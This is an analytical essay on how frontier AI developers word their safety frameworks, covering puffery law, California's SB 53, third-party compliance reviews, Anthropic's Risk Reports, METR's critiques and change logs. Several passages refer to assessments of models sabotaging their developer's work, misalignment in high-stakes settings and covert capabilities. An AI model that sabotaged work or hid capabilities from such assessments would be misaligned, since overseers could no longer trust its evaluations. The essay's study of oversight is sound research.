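A developer could face a similar choice if it wanted to attract both safety researchers who favour a long pause and investors who favour none. Suppose each group values its preferred policy at 100, the opposite policy at 0 and a definite short pause at 30. If both groups think a vague promise has an even chance of leading to their preferred policy rather than the opposite one, they value it at 50 and prefer it to the short pause. If they valued the short pause at 70, the developer would do better to promise the short pause. Vagueness therefore helps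 most with people who think compromises are nearly worthless, as some people on both sides of the AI debate do.

A company can sometimes please opposing groups without ambiguity, though. Karnofsky saw broad appeal in if-then commitments, and that appeal doesn't depend on a vague trigger.

### Puffery and checkable claims

American courts often reject lawsuits over vague corporate optimism, which lawyers call puffery. They usually reason that a sensible investor doesn't rely on superlatives. The law firm Akerman advises defence lawyers in cases about exaggerated AI claims to sort every disputed statement as either a concrete claim, such as a measured gain in efficiency, or a general aspiration. A concrete claim may support a lawsuit if it is false, but a general aspiration usually can't.

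The Daily Journal describes a case about safety in which the court treated a company's wish to "get as close to perfection as possible" as vague optimism that investors could not sue over. The company had also said that its safety "bears out in the statistics" and referred to "objective numbers" on the low likelihood of injury. The court considered those statements definite enough for a claim, though it dismissed the case.

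Lawyers have drawn a similar lesson from a lawsuit against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. Investors sued in December 2023, after a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, explain that Cruise's executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025 the court rejected the investors' claim about "fully driverless" but let them pursue the one about "Level 4", because an industry standard defines that term and gave the court something to compare with the facts.

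Pao and colleagues conclude that companies are safer using "plain, nontechnical language" in public. They also recommend checking statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn an aspiration into a testable claim.

The Cruise case supports this advice less clearly than it seems to. By their account, the court rejected the claim about "fully driverless" because reasonable investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. That meaning is fairly definite, so the phrase wasn't simply too vague to be false. Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm, reports that the court allowed a claim about another plain phrase, the chief executive's statement that the cars worked with "the human out of the loop". An investor could plausibly have taken this to mean that the cars needed no human input at all.

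For AI developers, the closest equivalent of Level 4 may be one of RAND's security levels. A company that claims to meet RAND's third level gives outsiders a definition to compare its security with, while one that claims "appropriate" security doesn't. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer "appropriate", even if its engineers are working to the third level.

Public legal guidance on SB 53 doesn't recommend vague frameworks. Kumayama and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, tell developers to check whether the law applies to them, draft a framework and set up a system for reporting incidents. They add that a published framework may be subject to California's False Advertising Law. A guide in the National Law Review recommends aligning the framework with established standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001. Doing so is sensible for managing risk, but by Pao and colleagues' reasoning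 it also gives a court a benchmark.

Law firms' published guidance comes closest to recommending vague wording when it favours plain language. That advice is about what companies tell investors and the public in general, where no law requires a particular level of detail. Law firms also publish such guidance partly to attract clients, and they may advise those clients differently in private.

Vague public statements may offer less protection as more laws require exact records. Cruise had publicly suggested that its car stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators a full account. The court found the two accounts different enough for a claim of deception to proceed. From January 2027, New York will require frontier developers to send confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. Under a new Connecticut law, large developers must give their directors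 a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous warnings about catastrophic risk. If a company tells the public that its risks are under control but its directors have read otherwise, plaintiffs could use the internal reports against it.

Pao and colleagues cite a count of only 16 securities class actions related to AI in 2025, though this was more than twice the number in 2023. None of the cases described here tested a promise in a frontier safety framework, so it is uncertain how a court would treat such a promise.

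Securities law can also encourage a company to say more about danger, because warnings can protect it from later claims that it hid a danger. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, appeared on 26 October. About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline.

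A warning doesn't commit a company to any particular response. The warnings Nolan quotes include no probabilities, although Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound like a normal company. That is one critic's interpretation, but investors and safety researchers do want to hear different things.

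### A legal document beside a voluntary one

A company can also separate its legally enforceable promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the legal requirements.

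Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy cover different risks. According to a page that Anthropic updated in July 2026, the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of that policy removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. Someone who read only the voluntary policy would think that Anthropic had stopped addressing those risks.

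There are reasonable arguments for keeping a company's voluntary policy separate from the document it writes for the law. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear weapons and cyberattacks but doesn't mention automated AI research, so a document written for the law will cover different topics from Anthropic's own policy. A company may also make more ambitious promises if it doesn't risk a fine for each one. In the model, a separate voluntary policy makes a breach less damaging to the company, which makes exact wording more attractive.

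Separating the voluntary policy from the document the law enforces could also help a company avoid accountability. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by breaking its own framework. If critics made the same accusation against Anthropic over its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could reply that the law enforces a different document. It could then put its most impressive promises in the voluntary policy and only modest ones in the legal version.

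This defence might not always work. SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, and it would be odd if a company could avoid the ban by retitling a document. But if Anthropic accurately described a voluntary promise and later dropped it, the state would probably find it harder to penalise the company than if the promise had been in the compliance framework.

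So far, the voluntary policy has not become more exact overall. Two months after the separation, Anthropic removed the promise to pause, though it later clarified its threshold for automated research. The new compliance framework probably didn't cause the removal, because the push for a rewrite began before SB 53 became law. Anthropic also published the change and explained it at length, so the separation didn't help it drop the promise unnoticed.

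### Whether the vagueness is strategic

No published study seems to have isolated developers' reasons for using vague wording. Stelling and colleagues documented a lot of discretionary language but didn't test the motives behind it. There are several innocent explanations, and each predicts something slightly different.

| Explanation for loose wording | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Real uncertainty | The company has no exact rule internally either, and its wording becomes more exact as the science improves |
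| Immature tests | The company drops a number when a test fails and adds a new one when a better test is available |
| Security | The missing details would help attackers, and trusted outsiders can still see them |
| Learning | Revisions make some duties stricter and others looser, and the company gives reasons |
| Inability to act alone | The company openly says which safeguards it will adopt only if its rivals do |
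| Strategic vagueness | Costly duties become looser when they are about to apply, even if the company has an exact rule internally |

Williams and Freund largely accept the explanation about rivals in Anthropic's case. But a company concerned about rivals doesn't need vague wording, because it can state its conditions exactly.

Developers often narrow a commitment around the time it first applies to them, but it is hard to tell why from the timing alone. Anthropic excluded skilled insiders from the threats covered by its level 3 security standard in May 2025, the same month that the standard first applied to one of its models. OpenAI announced its narrower reading of its misalignment safeguards when it released the first model that would have needed them. We would expect this timing if the developers had chosen vague wording strategically, but also if they had made honest drafting mistakes,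 because a company often discovers that a rule is unclear when it first has to apply it.

It may be more revealing to ask who benefits when a company settles an ambiguity. Besides these two changes, xAI decided that its honesty limit didn't apply to a coding model. Anthropic chose the reading of its automated research threshold that was harder for a model to reach, and later decided that its 90-day limit for publishing changes to Claude's constitution began only at deployment. All five decisions reduced what the company had to do. If companies were only clarifying unclear text, some of the decisions should have increased it.

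Five cases are too few to prove a pattern, especially since critics are more likely to publicise changes that weaken a policy. Anthropic's version 3.4 also added a second way for a model to reach the automated research threshold, which makes the duty stricter. Researchers could test for a pattern using Zhu's collection of frameworks. They could classify every change as stricter or looser without knowing which company made it or when, then check whether the looser changes cluster before major releases.

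Developers are sometimes vague for reasons other than uncertainty. OpenAI has an indicative threshold for its test with 41 software bugs but doesn't publish the number. Publishing it seems unlikely to help an attacker, though OpenAI may have another reason to keep it private. Anthropic set an exact test and a date for its work on jailbreaks, but put them in a Roadmap that it says contains no hard commitments. It evidently knew how to write a measurable goal but didn't want to be bound by it, and it was open about this. A company that wants to limit its liability can use a weaker verb and keep the rest of the sentence precise.

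If liability makes companies write vaguely, frameworks should have become looser after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, mainly at companies above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all weakened some wording in the first half of that year. But Google DeepMind had made its largest known changes in September 2025, before Newsom signed the law. xAI declared in December 2025 that its framework complied with SB 53, yet it kept its numerical limit on dishonesty, which a company worried about fines would have had good reason to remove. The EU's rules also changed during this period, so researchers would need to separate their effects from those of SB 53.

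Internal documents could settle individual cases. A draft in which a lawyer had deleted a workable threshold to avoid liability would be strong evidence of strategic vagueness, while a memo in which scientists explained that they could not measure the threshold would be strong evidence against it. Outsiders might see such documents through a lawsuit, a whistleblower or a subpoena like the one Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI. Karnofsky's account is the closest to an inside one so far, but it describes pressure to conclude that models had not reached the thresholds, not pressure to word the thresholds loosely.

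## How audits, risk reports and change logs let outsiders judge loosely worded policies

Outsiders rarely see the internal documents that would show why a company chose loose wording, but they can judge its policy without knowing its motives. Loose wording doesn't by itself prevent them from criticising the company. Courts similarly apply loosely worded laws every day, by working out what the words require after somebody has acted.

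Lawyers distinguish between rules, which lawmakers make precise in advance, and standards, which courts make precise after people have acted. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow contrasts a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour, which is a rule, with a ban on driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard. The rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to find out which limit makes sense. The standard takes more work to use because drivers have to predict what a court will accept, and the court has to study the question in each case. Rules therefore usually take less work overall when the conduct is common and uniform, and standards when it is rare or varied.

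According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced a specific testing commitment with a looser one in 2024. It had told its testers to use 1% of compute, or computing power, to draw out a model's full abilities. It then told them instead to match the effort it would expect from a real attacker, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

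Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exact version takes 50 days to write and one day per model to check, while the loose version takes five days to write and ten days per model to judge. The exact version then takes more work than the loose one for three models (53 days against 35) but less for ten (60 days against 105). Anthropic's explanation fits a case where the 1% figure becomes obsolete after every third model. Anthropic would then have to write four exact versions to cover ten models, which would take 210 days including the checks.

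The loose version also gives critics more work. To check the exact version, an outsider needs to know what share of compute the testers used, while checking the loose one requires knowing how hard an attacker would try and whether the testers tried as hard. A judge can settle a dispute over a speeding ticket, but Anthropic interprets its own policy. It now asks developers for a "strong argument" that risks are low, and concedes that developers may disagree about what makes such an argument good. Anthropic thinks that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

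### Third-party compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an independent organisation checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could pass with a framework that requires almost nothing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how such reviews could work and distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework and the way a company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

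No type of reviewer has all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience with compliance work and handling confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two, and describe three levels of ambition.

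| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists |
| Evidence | Public statements, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal process documents and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs and test results |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
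| If the company falls short | It delays nothing | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |

Research on audits suggests that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. Audits could also give companies evidence that a competitor keeps its promises. This might reduce the pressure on Meta and OpenAI to lower their own standards, because both partly define acceptable risk by what other companies release.

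Homewood and colleagues also warn that reviewers can leak secrets or create new ways for attackers to get in. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They add that a reviewer may be lenient to keep a large client, and that employees may hide problems if they fear retaliation.

Vague wording can also limit what a compliance review shows. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, and a company can comply with that sentence without consulting anyone. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of commitments like this could become "mere box-ticking exercises". A reviewer might also have to report that it can't tell whether the company complied.

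The company can fix this by translating loose commitments into controls, which are definite measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In one of the paper's examples, the objective of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release becomes five controls, including having two staff members monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

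But the company, or a firm it pays, wrote the specific text that the framework lacked. Outsiders can't ask why the threat review is quarterly rather than monthly unless they see the list of controls, and even under the comprehensive approach the public gets only a summary. They receive a verdict, which is useful if they trust the reviewer, but little they can examine themselves.

Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check, for example, whether Anthropic publishes each Risk Report within 30 days of the end of the period it covers. The August 2026 report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August, 30 days later. The reviewer would not judge whether the report's arguments were strong.

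### What Anthropic's Risk Reports contain

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports when it dropped its promise to pause. Every three to six months, it must describe the threats it considers, the evidence of what its models can do, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and report any noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

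A risk report can be much more specific than the policy behind it. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The policy calls only for a strong argument, but a critic can challenge one of the published claims and show which conclusions depend on it.

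Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, did something similar without special access. Most news coverage of the August report focused on misalignment, because Anthropic had raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low". Constantin thought it was more serious that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not run for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms contractors used to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

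A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so Anthropic's usual reviews could not have caught any misuse. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Anthropic also conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the firms that supplied the contractors.

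No outsider could have discovered this gap by reading the policy, however exact its wording. Readers learned of it from the Risk Report, and it looks like a failure partly because they could compare the report with Anthropic's May 2025 announcement that it was deploying models with these filters.

### What METR has said about the reports

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the published version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition holds. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, has also been able to request a review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thought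 it should do so next time.

In practice, METR has reviewed several risk reports. The first review was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Reviewing a company's argument is easier than assessing the risk from scratch, but the company chooses the evidence and the argument's structure.

The most detailed of these criticisms appear in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic's February report concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

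The lowest answer survey participants could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. Five participants initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

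METR also objected to the reasoning, because AI that can't fully automate research might still run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and this could speed up progress dangerously. METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use, but judged the report's evidence inadequate.

These are substantive criticisms, and METR suggested remedies, such as an answer for chances below 1%. It also expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer. It published one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the correction, and recommended reading the first (METR, 2026), so readers could still see the original mistake. METR had followed a similar procedure with a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally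 clear but called for more analysis in places.

### A report afterwards or a threshold beforehand

Nobody has measured whether Risk Reports attract better criticism than thresholds. METR's reviews don't settle this, because Anthropic had asked METR to look for faults and given it private material. METR learned about the missing survey answer only from correspondence with Anthropic. Counting objections would also be misleading, because a long report contains more statements to criticise than a one-sentence threshold.

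METR's later work suggests that critics benefit from having both evidence about a company's models and a threshold to compare them with. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". METR needed both the evidence and the threshold to make this criticism. If Anthropic had published only a general rating of the risk, METR would have had nothing to disagree with, because it accepted the rating.

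A threshold can also prompt action earlier than a review can. METR published this review on 5 November, 83 days after the report and 113 days after the date it covered. By one estimate, the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles in roughly three and a half months, so the newest models in November might have handled tasks twice as long as the models METR was discussing could. A review published in November can show that a company should have acted differently in July, but the company has made that decision by then. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. This shortens the delay, but the requirement again depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

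### Corrections and retreats in the change log

A loosely worded policy may be easier to judge if the company records how it has changed. Anthropic promises to list the differences between versions and often gives its reasons, and critics can test those reasons.

| Change | Anthropic's reason | What a reader could ask |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer promises to define the next safety level before it builds models at the current one (March 2025) | Dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into levels | Why not promise to define the next threshold in advance? |
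| Its level 3 security need not stop skilled insiders (May 2025) | Attackers are more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights, and few employees could steal them | Could one thief give the weights to many attackers? |
| It revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (May 2026) | To "better track the threat model of concern" | What was wrong with the old threshold? |
| It will show fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and no longer to all staff with regular clearance (July 2026) | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely | Will enough people notice if the public version leaves out too much? |

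The last change matters because Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version is misleading. Its reason for the change is sensible for a growing company, and most staff still receive a lightly redacted version, but a reader can accept that reason and conclude that the check has become weaker.

The reason given for the May 2026 change is too general to test, though Anthropic discusses the new threshold in the August Risk Report. By contrast, the log explains in some detail how Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research. If a chip shortage halved the pace of AI progress but AI tools doubled it again, the overall pace would be unchanged, and under version 3.4 the models would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress might continue at the same rate. A critic could reply that the pace might double as soon as the shortage ended.

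This explanation shows readers which assumption to examine, though it doesn't prove that the change was a correction. A correction should address the same danger more accurately, while a retreat leaves more of the danger uncovered or requires less of the company. Some changes do both, and Anthropic's replacement of the 1% figure for testing may be one of them, if it improved the tests but made them harder for outsiders to check.

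Companies write their own logs and can leave changes out, as Google DeepMind did for version 3.1, so readers still need the old versions.

### Who controls the evidence

The main objection to all these methods is that the company still controls most of the information. Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", since it decides what to redact and rarely has to obtain an outside review. They rejected the excuse that few organisations could do such reviews, arguing that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to work with them.

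Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. The same terms applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

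An audited company can still require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

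Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot outside assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Funding also raises doubts about evaluators' independence. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic agreed that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither yet existed. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*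 (2026) also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Critics can cite Anthropic's own policy, which bars organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic from reviewing Risk Reports. Its example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue, reputation and success. Accenture has many other clients, so it isn't dependent in that sense, but a critic could ask whether a billion-dollar partnership counts as a financial interest. Anthropic could answer that Accenture's job is to evaluate models and safeguards, and that these conditions apply only to reviewers of Risk Reports.

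A legal duty, such as the audit requirement that Illinois will impose from 2028, would make outside scrutiny depend less on a company's goodwill, but auditors would still need a way to decide whether safeguards are "appropriate". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.
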